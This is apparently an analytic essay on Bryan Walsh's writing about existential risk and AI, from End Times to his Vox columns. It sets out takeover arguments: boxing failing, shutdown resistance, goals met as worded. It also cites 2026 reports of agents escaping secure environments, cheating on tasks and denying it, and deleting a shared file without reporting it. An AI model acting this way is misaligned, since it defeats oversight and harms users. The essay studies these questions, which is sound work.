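# Bryan Walsh on existential risk and AI, from End Times to Future Perfect

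## Existential risk in End Times and the place of AI among the threats

Bryan Walsh is a journalist who writes about how humanity could end and how people might prevent it. *End Times* (Walsh, 2019) surveys eight such dangers for general readers, from asteroids to artificial intelligence. The book came out in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when few people outside a small research community treated AI as a threat to human survival. Walsh has written and edited a good deal about AI since then. To judge whether his view of the danger has changed, we first need to know what it was in 2019.

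In 15 years at TIME, Walsh covered SARS from Hong Kong, avian flu in Southeast Asia and then climate change, and he said in International Policy Digest's *Q&A with ‘End Times’ Author Bryan Walsh* that this reporting led him directly to *End Times*. He was the launch editor of OneZero, Medium's science and technology publication, and then future correspondent at Axios, where his beat included AI and advanced biotechnology, according to Talking Biz News. In 2021 he became editor of Future Perfect, a section Vox had launched in 2018 to cover large, neglected problems and how to solve them. Vox later promoted him to editorial director over that section and three other teams (Vox, 2023). Roush (2026) reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving* that he had left to be a senior editor and writer at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that funds work on AI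 safety, among much else.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. In *Yellowstone's supervolcano*, a video by the media company Freethink, Walsh described the second possibility as a loss of population so great that no recognisable human future would remain. Others, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, define the category more broadly. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord treated extinction as the easiest form to grasp, but also included irreversible collapse and permanent dystopia. Walsh wrote mainly about extinction, but the broader definition matters for AI because a machine could in principle take control permanently and leave people alive.

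Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Nobody had built such a system by 2019; the programs that beat human champions at chess or Go could do little else. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, which may differ from what they told it to do.

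### Why extinction would be worse than its death toll

Walsh opens the book with an argument from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving one percent could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. The journalist Jonathan Schell had made a similar point about nuclear weapons in 1982. According to The New York Review of Books, Schell compared the extinction of so young a species to "a case of infant mortality".

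Four premises carry the argument:

1. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later human life.
2. Those later lives could greatly outnumber the present ones.
3. It is a moral loss when good lives that could have followed never happen.
4. People can lower the chance of extinction.

If all four hold, even a small cut in that chance is worth a great deal. On the Princeton Alumni Weekly podcast in 2019, Walsh gave a rough scale for the second premise, saying that extinction might prevent tens or hundreds of billions of future lives, or more. In the written Q&A, he noted that *Homo sapiens* is a few hundred thousand years old and that an average mammal species lasts around a million. Ord gave a much larger figure in *The Precipice*, where he wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough time for millions of generations.

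A small calculation shows how the size of the loss can make up for the smallness of the odds. The review in Science News' *‘End Times’ explores the catastrophic events that could kill us all* puts the yearly chance of a giant asteroid impact at 0.000005 percent, or one in 20 million. Suppose such an impact would kill all 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The expected toll, meaning the average over a very long run of years, is

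5 × 10⁻⁸ × 7.7 × 10⁹ = 385 deaths a year.

In practice, almost every year would bring no deaths, and about one in 20 million would bring everyone's. If we also count 100 billion future people, a number well within Walsh's range, their share of the expected loss is 5 × 10⁻⁸ × 10¹¹, or 5,000 lives a year. Nobody knows how many future people to count, and the result grows in proportion to that number, so a trillion would make it 50,000.

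Critics mostly attack the third premise. They argue that a person who never comes to exist cannot miss being alive, so extinction harms only the people it kills. They can still care about the generations who will exist whatever happens, and want a stable climate for them, but extinction leaves no later generation to have been wronged. If these critics are right, the 5,000 drops out of the sum and the 385 stays. Walsh's own argument is open to the same challenge. Open Letters Review's *End Times by Bryan Walsh* quotes him reasoning from the duty to save a life in danger to a stronger duty towards all the generations to come. But someone in danger already exists, and these critics deny that merely possible people have the same claim.

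Defenders of the premise reply that most people think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to live in unrelieved agony, although a child who is never conceived gains nothing from the restraint. If the misery of a possible life counts against creating it, critics must explain why the happiness of a possible life does not count in favor. Some philosophers accept that burden and defend the asymmetry, and the dispute remains open. But one can reach Walsh's practical conclusion without settling it. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people agree more on the need to prevent extinction than on why it would be so bad. Billions of people will die in any case, many of them early and badly, but extinction seems different because nobody would survive them. Someone can care about that because some work needs successors to finish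 it, without giving any weight to unborn lives. Walsh drew on a similar idea when he told the Princeton podcast that the birth of his son, while he was writing the book, had given him a sense of membership in the future.

### The eight threats

The book covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, disease, biotechnology, AI and extraterrestrials, in that order. Natural threats mostly come before human-made ones, and Walsh dated the change to 16 July 1945, when the Trinity test of the first atomic bomb gave people the means to destroy themselves. The exceptions are disease, a natural threat that comes after nuclear war and climate change, and extraterrestrials, which fit neither group. Walsh left out gamma-ray bursts and the death of the sun because they are rarer still and impossible to prevent.

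Asteroids worried Walsh least. An impact was unlikely, and he pointed out that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit years ahead, which makes this the most predictable of the dangers. They had already found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre. A spacecraft that rammed an asteroid early enough could slow it so that it missed the Earth, and in 2022 NASA showed that such a collision does change an asteroid's orbit.

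Supervolcanoes erupt far more often than giant asteroids hit Earth. Walsh put the interval between eruptions at 20,000 or 30,000 years, which is a 0.3 to 0.5 percent chance per century, compared with 0.0005 percent for a giant asteroid. The deaths would come mostly from cold. Sulphur and ash would dim the sun, temperatures could fall by 15 degrees Fahrenheit or more, and harvests would fail. Some researchers believe that Toba, in Sumatra, brought humanity close to extinction about 74,000 years ago. People survived it, though, so the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of an eruption.

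A stronger claim about volcanoes is also attributed to Walsh. A caption on Big Think's profile page, *Bryan Walsh*, quotes him as calling supervolcanoes the "single, biggest threat to the human race." In the Freethink video the quote comes from, he called them "the single biggest natural threat to the future of the human race". The caption omits "natural", so it compares supervolcanoes with all threats, including nuclear war and AI, rather than only with natural ones such as asteroids. On the Princeton podcast, he credited the ranking to experts on existential risk, again among natural dangers only, and added that he did not worry about super-eruptions very much.

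He thought nuclear war would be the most likely cause if the world ended that day. He considered a deliberate attack less likely than a misread signal or a crisis that got out of hand, and he expected smoke from burning cities to cause something like a volcanic winter. Unlike many campaigners, he thought climate change would do great harm but would threaten the species only if the world almost completely failed to cut emissions and the climate responded in an extreme way. He feared it more as a source of instability that would make wars and pandemics more likely. He also used climate change to explain why people neglect slow dangers. In brain scans, he said, the region that lights up when people think of themselves responds more weakly when they picture themselves 20 years later.

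Infectious disease has killed more people than any war or natural disaster, yet Walsh doubted that a natural pathogen could wipe out humanity. The deadliest tend to spread poorly, as Ebola does, and the most contagious, such as measles, generally don't kill their hosts. Gene editing and synthetic biology could remove that limit by letting someone design a virus that is both contagious and lethal. Terrorists might do this on purpose, or laboratories by accident, and the tools were getting cheaper every year, much as computers had. On the podcast he called biotechnology "the most dangerous risk" and the one that worried him most for the future. KERA's *Why You Should Fear Volcanoes More Than Ebola* (2019), the Dallas radio station's blurb for an interview with him, also suggests that gene editing may be what wipes us out in the end.

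Extraterrestrials come last, and Walsh was less interested in invasion, which he thought humans would lose, than in the absence of signals after decades of searching. One explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves once their technology reaches a certain level, which would be a bad sign for ours.

### How much AI mattered to Walsh in 2019

AI's position as seventh of the eight threats is weak evidence of how much Walsh feared it, since the book begins with the danger he feared least. His remarks to the Princeton Alumni Weekly are a better guide. He ranked biotechnology first among future risks and nuclear war first among present ones. He called AI "tricky" because he did not know whether the danger was real. AGI might prove impossible to build, leaving little to fear, but if someone built it and superintelligence followed, he could not see how people would keep control.

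That judgement combines the chance that anyone can create such a machine with the chance that people fail to control it if they do. He treated the first as unknown and the second as close to certain, which leaves the overall risk unknown. He gave no odds of an AI catastrophe in either the podcast or the Q&A. His written answers to International Policy Digest are calmer but compatible. There he named biotechnology and AI as new technologies whose risks society should reduce early, and described most of the book's dangers as very unlikely within a lifetime.

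Literary Hub published an extract from the AI chapter under the headline *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*, which again overstates Walsh's view. In the extract, he allows that AGI may be impossible, and he sees a drawback in that too, since humanity would then have no AI to help defend it against the other threats. So in 2019 AI was among the few dangers he took most seriously, somewhere behind biotechnology, and it was the one he was least sure existed.

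### Reception

Most reviewers paid AI less attention than Walsh had. Kirkus Reviews warmly recommended the book and singled out nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, climate change and a supervirus, but did not mention AI. Science News left AI out of its list of the greatest risks in the book. In Open Letters Review, Steve Donoghue treated AI as a joke, parodying the experts' reassurances by writing that it might have nightmarish powers but would not be so rude as to use them. He found the pandemic chapter, published about four months before Covid-19 emerged, among the most engaging because the threat was tangible, and thought nothing was more frightening than a flu virus 20 percent tougher than existing ones.

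Reviewers differed on the book's tone. In 2019, San Francisco Book Review gave *End Times* four stars out of five and found its outlook rather dreary, while Publishers Weekly warned that readers who craved doom would be disappointed. Future Perfect, which Walsh joined two years later, found the book "ultimately hopeful", and Hachette still uses that line to promote it.

Reviewers disagreed more sharply over remedies. Science News thought the book stood out for its practical proposals, citing asteroid deflection, carbon capture and a $3.5 billion scheme to cool the magma under a supervolcano. Publishers Weekly called the book "well-intentioned but unsatisfying", short of clear answers and reliant on a vague "existential hope". Each verdict is fair for different chapters. Walsh could point to telescopes and spacecraft as defences against an asteroid. The phrase "existential hope" comes from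 his AI chapter, where he applied it to a superintelligence that would understand human wishes as a best friend does, which nobody in 2019 knew how to build.

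## The argument of End Times that superintelligent AI could end humanity

Walsh argued in 2019 that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone without malice. In the extract from his AI chapter published on Literary Hub, he pictures a superintelligence as an optimiser, a program that searches for the most efficient way to reach the goal its makers gave it. It would kill people because they were in the way, or because killing them made the job slightly easier. He sets aside the robot rebellions of film because revenge and conquest are human motives that a machine would not have.

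The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI may be possible, and it could arrive within decades.
2. An AGI that can improve its own design could become a superintelligence before people have time to prepare.
3. People could not keep a superintelligence confined.
4. It would stop anyone who tried to switch it off, because a machine that is not running cannot reach its goal.
5. It would pursue the goal as worded, whatever its makers had meant.
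6. So people must give it the right goal before it becomes superintelligent.

A critic can attack any of the first five claims separately. Some look stronger now than they did in 2019, and the one about wording needs rewriting.

### Whether and when AGI will arrive

Walsh presents the sceptics' case fairly. Anyone who had used Siri or Alexa knew how limited consumer AI was, and he quotes Andrew Ng, a former head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Walsh adds that nobody understands human consciousness, and that biological brains may have something machines cannot reproduce. This matters less than he suggests, because his argument depends only on a machine being very good at achieving goals, and such a machine could endanger people without being conscious. Against the sceptics, he points out that computers don't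 tire or forget, and work far faster than brains. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

The book's timelines come mostly from enthusiasts. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, expected human-level AI by 2029 and something like superintelligence by 2045. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, said 2047. Vernor Vinge, who introduced the idea of a technological singularity, predicted in 1993 that it would come between 2005 and 2030.

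Walsh also cites a survey of AI experts in which, he writes, the median optimistic answer for AGI was 2022 and the median pessimistic answer was 2075. In fact, the survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asked each person for the dates by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. So a typical respondent thought such a machine very unlikely by 2022, and Walsh left out 2040, the date closest to a best guess. The 53 years between his two dates reflect a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement between optimistic and pessimistic experts.

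The survey is weak evidence for any date. Only 170 of the 549 people invited in 2012 and 2013 replied, and 72 of those who replied had attended conferences on AGI and were more likely than most to believe in it. Twenty-eight people answered "never" when asked for the 90 percent date, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians.

Walsh's reply to the doubters does not depend on when superintelligence will arrive. He complains that experts who think it won't come soon often talk as if it will never come, and he compares this to ignoring climate change because scientists can't say exactly how bad it will be. He also borrows Stephen Hawking's comparison that if aliens told us they would arrive in a few decades, we would not simply leave the lights on for them. This is a good answer to Ng because it shows that a distant danger deserves attention, though how much it deserves depends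 on the rest of the argument.

### From a seed AI to a fast takeoff

Walsh takes the mechanism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence. Programmers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design, and each improved version is better at designing the next. If each round is quick, the system could pass from human level to far beyond it before its makers understand what is happening. Walsh thought this "fast takeoff" was the most dangerous way for superintelligence to arrive. He asks readers to imagine the nuclear arsenals of 1983 appearing all at once in 1945, without the safety arrangements the Cold War powers built up in between, and doubts that the world would have survived.

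His evidence that machines can improve themselves is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of how to play Go well and came to play far above human level. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. An AI has no comparable way to check whether a change has made it better at thinking in general, and finding out may take slow experiments and a lot of hardware.

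The experts whose predicted dates Walsh cites did not expect a fast takeoff either. Müller and Bostrom asked them how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI. The median answer was 10 percent overall and 5 percent among the most-cited AI researchers. When the period was 30 years, the overall median was 75 percent. Walsh does not mention these answers in the extract, although they concern the scenario he feared most.

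A slower arrival would not remove the danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of AIs of roughly human ability could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons, even if none of them were superintelligent. But a slow takeoff does offer the chance to make mistakes while they are still small enough to correct.

### Confinement and the off switch

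The obvious precaution is to "box" the AI, which means cutting it off from the internet and letting it communicate only through a human. Walsh expected this to fail. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between Einstein and a mouse, and Walsh reasoned that a machine that much smarter would find the right bribe, threat or flattery to get the human to connect it.

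AI agents far less capable than the superintelligence Walsh describes have already escaped containment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Walsh's doubts about boxing therefore look well founded. But people discovered these breaches and could respond, a chance his argument assumes they would not get with a superintelligence.

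His claim about the off switch does not require the AI to have a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running, so an AI that plans ahead has a reason to prevent a shutdown. The same reasoning applies to money, energy and power, which are useful for nearly any purpose. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument applies best to a system that pursues one goal over a long period, and much less to one that answers a question and stops.

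Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a more ordinary reason to doubt that people could turn off an AI. He asks whether society could turn off Facebook if it proved harmful on balance. Too many people depend on it and too many powerful interests want it to continue. The same would be true of a widely used AI, even if it did nothing to defend itself.

Even good safeguards would have to last. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over a few thousand years, during which small risks accumulate. Suppose that in any one year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a dangerous AI gets past every safeguard and destroys humanity, and that the years are independent. The chance of surviving 3,000 years is then

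0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If people learned from near misses, or used AI to improve the safeguards, the odds could be much better. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because safety could lag behind each time AI gains a new capability.

### Goals met as worded

Walsh's best-known examples concern the wording of the goal. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then touched his food and his daughter. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the survey, calls this perverse instantiation, which means fulfilling a goal as worded in a way that defeats its purpose. Walsh imagines an AI told to make people happy that puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, and another that consumes the planet to power its work on a mathematical problem. He also uses an example from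 Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI running a paper clip factory is told to maximise production and turns everything in the universe into paper clips.

He knew these examples sounded absurd, so he added a real one from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same gates over and over because that earned more points than finishing the race. Its designers wanted it to win but had rewarded it for scoring. The paper clip factory has the same gap between what the designers measured and what they wanted.

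Walsh concluded that we cannot expect an AI to know what we mean, only what we say or program. This claim has dated, because current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and usually grasp what an ordinary request means. Someone who asks one how to be happier will get advice about sleep and friends rather than a plan for electrodes. The claim was also in tension with Walsh's own prediction that a superintelligence would "instantly decode" human psychology. A machine that understood people well enough to manipulate its guards would know what they meant by "happy", but it might have no reason to act on that knowledge if its training had rewarded something else.

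A good deal of evidence supports that revised claim. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

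| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

One AI agent's run could almost be a modern version of the Midas story. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared file store. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

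Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, explicitly told 22 models not to cheat on 23 security tasks. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar work, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

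Whether an AI agent cheats still depends partly on how its task is worded, and also on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when its label showed that it had been rejected, so a developer who catches one cheating agent may be too late to stop the others.

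These results only partly support Walsh. He presented perverse instantiation as a result of optimisation itself, yet the rates in the table run from under 1 percent to over 60. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, which suggests that how a developer trains a model makes a large difference. But an agent that cheated at the lowest rate would still do so about 8,000 times in a million such tasks. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the reason to care about small cases. InternetUA describes some supporting evidence from Anthropic research, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Even so, deleting a file is far less serious than ending humanity, and whether such a system could do that much harm depends on how much power it would have.

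### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can control a superintelligence once it exists, its makers must choose a good goal for it beforehand. Walsh thought this would be hard for two reasons. First, people disagree about what is right. He gives the example of driverless cars, whose programmers must decide whether a car should protect its driver or a pedestrian. Ethicists have argued about such choices for decades. Second, the makers must convey the values they choose to the machine. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute asked Walsh how anyone could do this with a system that has no intuitions or history in common with us. Language models have made conveying values easier, since they learn from what people have written about them, but getting a model to act on those values reliably is still an unsolved problem.

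Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were (the "extrapolated" part). It would then act where those improved wishes agree (the "coherent" part). Programmers would not have to write a list of correct values. An AI of this kind would have recognized that Midas wanted to be rich but also wanted his daughter alive, and would have taken back his wish after a minute's thought.

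But the proposal describes a goal without explaining how to give it to an AI. Programmers would still have to make the AI pursue people's considered wishes rather than a measurable substitute, like the points that stood in for winning in the boat race. No one knows whether the wishes of billions of people would converge, either. If well-informed people still disagreed about the driverless car, the AI would have no common wish to follow.

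Walsh wanted human flourishing to be the AI's only goal, but Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity could survive if the AI just had no reason to destroy us. It might, for example, care only about obscure mathematics. They are not optimistic about this either, because such an AI would still compete with people for energy and materials, and because companies would keep building new systems until they had one they could use.

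### Where the argument can fail

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main routes. Science may never produce an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments may ban such systems. Powerful AIs may have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. Or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of that is

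P(doom) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d),

where each letter is the chance that one route works if the earlier ones have failed. With 50 percent for each, the result is 6.25 percent. With 10 percent for each it is about 66 percent, and with 90 percent it is one in 10,000.

Walsh takes the first route seriously and puts most of his hope in the third. He says little about a ban, although Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told him that people should either never give AI such capacity or make sure it will use it well. He regards the fourth route as hopeless. Setting *d* to zero and leaving the others at 50 percent gives 12.5 percent, twice the earlier result. The inputs are guesses, but the formula shows what someone must believe to dismiss the danger. For the result to fall below 1 percent, either each route must have a better than 68 percent chance of working, assuming equal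 chances, or at least one must be nearly certain to work.

Nielsen thinks Walsh's preferred route would not be enough even if it succeeded. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A well-aligned system refuses, but Nielsen argues that armies and open-source groups will build systems with different limits. He cites work in which researchers removed the safeguards from an open model for a few hundred dollars. In his view, the danger lies in the power AI gives to whoever uses it, whether or not a machine ever escapes control. He worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible therefore dismiss the whole risk. He also argues that alignment work makes AI a better product and so speeds up its development.

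This matters for *End Times* because Walsh covered the two dangers in separate chapters. He feared biotechnology more than AI, largely because someone might design such a virus. If AI supplied the missing skill, his greatest fear about the future could come true without a seed AI or a fast takeoff. Nielsen accepts that screening, policing and other institutions might cope, as they usually have with new technology, if AI improves slowly enough for them to keep up.

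The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that treats AI as a powerful tool whose effects people can manage. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they also distinguish capability from power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, whose work will increasingly consist of supervising AI. Their distinction challenges the weakest point in Walsh's chapter. He calls a superintelligence infinitely more intelligent than us and "therefore infinitely more powerful", but says little to defend that inference, even though a brilliant adviser with no money, staff or authority may accomplish very little.

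Still, people can give machines power that the machines have not seized. Nielsen points to trading algorithms and to the Soviet Dead Hand system, which was built to launch nuclear missiles automatically if the leadership died. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay by oliviahelens, accepts that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The dispute with Walsh is narrower and concerns whether people will keep enough authority over AI, and have enough time, to correct its failures. Each side can cite the incidents of 2026, because the agents got out but people found out in time to respond.

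### AI as a hope against the other threats

The Literary Hub extract has a gloomy headline but ends with some hope about AI. Walsh writes that, given enough time, an asteroid, a war, a disease or another threat will wipe us out unless we become much wiser. He argues that a safe superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, and that building it would prove we were wise enough to deserve them. He calls this a slim hope, and perhaps an impossible one.

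On this view, a permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive humanity of a possible defence, but that is no reason to hurry. The natural threats, at least, are rare enough that people could take a century or more to make AI safe.

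## Walsh's journalism on AI at Axios and Vox

Seven months after *End Times* came out, Walsh interviewed Toby Ord for the Axios article *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Ord had just put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He thought human extinction was most likely to come from an engineered pandemic or out-of-control AI, and did not consider Covid-19 a plausible cause. But he pointed out that people learn mostly by trial and error, and that they lose the will to pay for defences once the last disaster fades from memory. Walsh concluded that some mistakes may leave us no chance to learn from them.

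Extinction is central to that article, and AI ties for first in Ord's ranking of the possible causes. The AI stories Walsh covered soon turned to more immediate dangers.

### GPT-3, bias and baseball

That summer OpenAI began letting selected people try GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT later developed. OpenAI had trained it on half a trillion words to predict the next word. According to Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020), GPT-3 could imitate Walt Whitman and write computer code, but it lost the thread of an argument after a few paragraphs. The article described GPT-3 as far from genuine artificial intelligence, but presciently suggested that people might remember it as the moment when AI began "seeping into everything we do". The article named bias learned from the internet, misinformation, phishing and hacking as dangers, but did not mention extinction.

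The article also led that day's issue of Axios Future, the newsletter that covered Walsh's beat. The sixth and last item, on sports, did discuss the existential threat from AGI. Axios (2020) compared modern baseball to a powerful but badly aligned AI. Teams had learned from statistics that the best way to win was to aim for home runs and walks on offence and strikeouts on defence. In 2019 a record 35.1 percent of plate appearances ended in one of those three outcomes, up from 27.4 percent in 2005. Fielders have nothing to do in any of the three, and fans were losing interest. The item also used the boat-racing program from *End Times* and warned that "very bad things could happen" if a more powerful AI behaved in the same way.

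The comparison works better than the Midas story in one respect, because nobody in baseball misunderstood the goal. Teams knew that spectators wanted action, but they were rewarded for winning. Current language models can fail in the same way when they cheat on tasks. A longer version of the comparison, which appeared in spring 2023 after the release of GPT-4, described baseball's remedy. The league had introduced a pitch clock, enlarged the bases and limited where fielders could stand. It could do this because it still controlled the rules, but *End Times* argued that people would lose that control over a superintelligence.

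Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* reports on Georgetown University researchers who examined whether GPT-3 could run a propaganda campaign like the one Russia's Internet Research Agency mounted during the 2016 American election. They found that no existing system could replace the whole agency, but that the software was frightening when experienced operators used it. The danger in this case came from how people used the tool rather than from losing control of it.

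### Against doomerism

After Walsh became editor of Future Perfect in 2021, he edited much of the section's AI coverage rather than writing it. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Vox's *Against doomerism* (2023) introduced a set of essays meant to leave readers more hopeful. Walsh contributed an optimistic essay on progress, while a colleague urged caution about AI in *The case for slowing down AI*.

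Walsh's 2023 Vox essay *The doomers are wrong about humanity’s future* contains the sentence that is hardest to reconcile with his book. He wrote that the biggest danger we face is that we will stop believing in progress, not that AI "will rise up and overthrow us all" or that democracy will crumble. He thought belief in progress produces the policies and inventions that solve everything else, so losing it would make every other threat harder to deal with.

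His best example is fertiliser. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that Britain could run out of food because the world's natural supplies of nitrogen were dwindling. Less than 20 years later, two German scientists had found a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and by one estimate half of humanity now depends on it. This fertiliser polluted the sea and added to climate change, and farmers are learning to use less of it. Walsh concluded that progress creates new problems, which people have almost always solved.

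This argument works better for fertiliser than for extinction, because chemists could have tried again if their first attempt to fix nitrogen had failed. A species has a perfect survival record until something wipes it out, so 300,000 years of survival is little evidence about the danger that finally does. Walsh had made much the same point in 2020, when he wrote about mistakes that leave no chance to learn. In the essay, he acknowledged that past success guarantees nothing, and he wanted better biosecurity against "existential threats we've inadvertently created". But he gave AI little more than a clause and did not explain why he ranked it below a loss of faith in progress.

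His other remarks from this period are brief. In April 2024 Walsh signed a note asking readers to support Vox's journalism on AI, a technology he called part of the future "for better and for worse". He did not mention extinction in the note, but his author page at Vox describes *End Times* as a book about "existential risks like AI, pandemics, and nuclear war". That list puts AI before the two dangers he had ranked highest in 2019.

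### Good News and the columns of 2025

In 2025 Walsh started *Good News*, a weekly newsletter about positive developments. He told new subscribers that he had spent much of his career on what could go really wrong, and had written a book about it. Now he would ask "what is going right — and what could go really right". He thought the news media's attention to threats was hiding real achievements, though he wrote that he did not want to ignore problems.

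A newsletter with that purpose would cover flood warnings and leave out rogue superintelligence whatever Walsh believed, so the omission is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying about extinction. But Walsh chose that purpose himself, and his choice shows what he thought readers were missing.

Walsh published about 50 pieces at Vox between late March and the end of December 2025. Judging by their titles, five were mainly about AI. In the first, on 4 May, he made what he called the life-or-death case for self-driving cars, because people drive while distracted, drowsy or angry. Zipper (2026) was more sceptical, answering "We Don't Know" to the title question of his Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*

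Deaths are hard to settle because they are rare. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving fleet were exactly as dangerous as a human driver with one death per 100 million miles. The chance that it would cover 300 million miles without a death is

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

So a fleet needs a spotless record of about that length before anyone can be confident that it kills fewer people. Minor crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence about safety sooner. The case for or against self-driving cars has almost no bearing on superintelligence.

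On 31 May Walsh turned to AI in general with "These stories could change how you feel about AI". According to the extract in *Inspiring News Stories*, he argued that coverage of AI was mostly negative and risked hiding what could go right. One of his examples was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that helps researchers design drugs by predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Another was Google's Flood Hub, which gives seven-day warnings to 700 million people in 100 countries. It forecasts how high a river will rise, even where there is no gauge, and maps which fields and roads the water will cover.

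Two autumn columns were less cheerful. Walsh opened *The age of endless AI slop is here* (2025) by judging OpenAI against the promise in its mission statement that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Slop is the common name for low-quality, machine-made text, pictures and video, which are now widespread online. In November he wrote about synthetic voices of dead celebrities. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, had opened a marketplace for famous voices, and Walsh asked what rights artists should keep over their work and voices after they die. He began with Franz Kafka, whose friend Max Brod ignored Kafka's request to burn his unpublished writing.

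When Walsh criticised AI in these two 2025 columns, he wrote about culture and consent. The columns are better evidence of his priorities than the cheerful ones, because the newsletter's focus on good news can't explain why he chose these subjects.

### AI as a source of new ideas

Walsh made his fullest case for AI in Vox's *We’re running out of good ideas* (2025), published on 13 December. The argument has three premises:

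1. Americans distrust AI, partly because its disquieting uses get most of the attention.
2. Prosperity depends on new ideas, and each researcher is producing fewer of them.
3. AI can make researchers much more productive.

Walsh concluded that people should insist that as much AI as possible goes towards science that improves health, energy and the climate, rather than ban AI or worship it.

The polls he cites support the first half of the first premise. In a Pew survey, 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 57 percent rated the risks to society as high, and 25 percent rated the benefits as high. In another poll, 2 percent fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. None of these figures shows why people feel as they do. Someone who knows about AlphaFold may still fear for their job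 or for humanity's survival.

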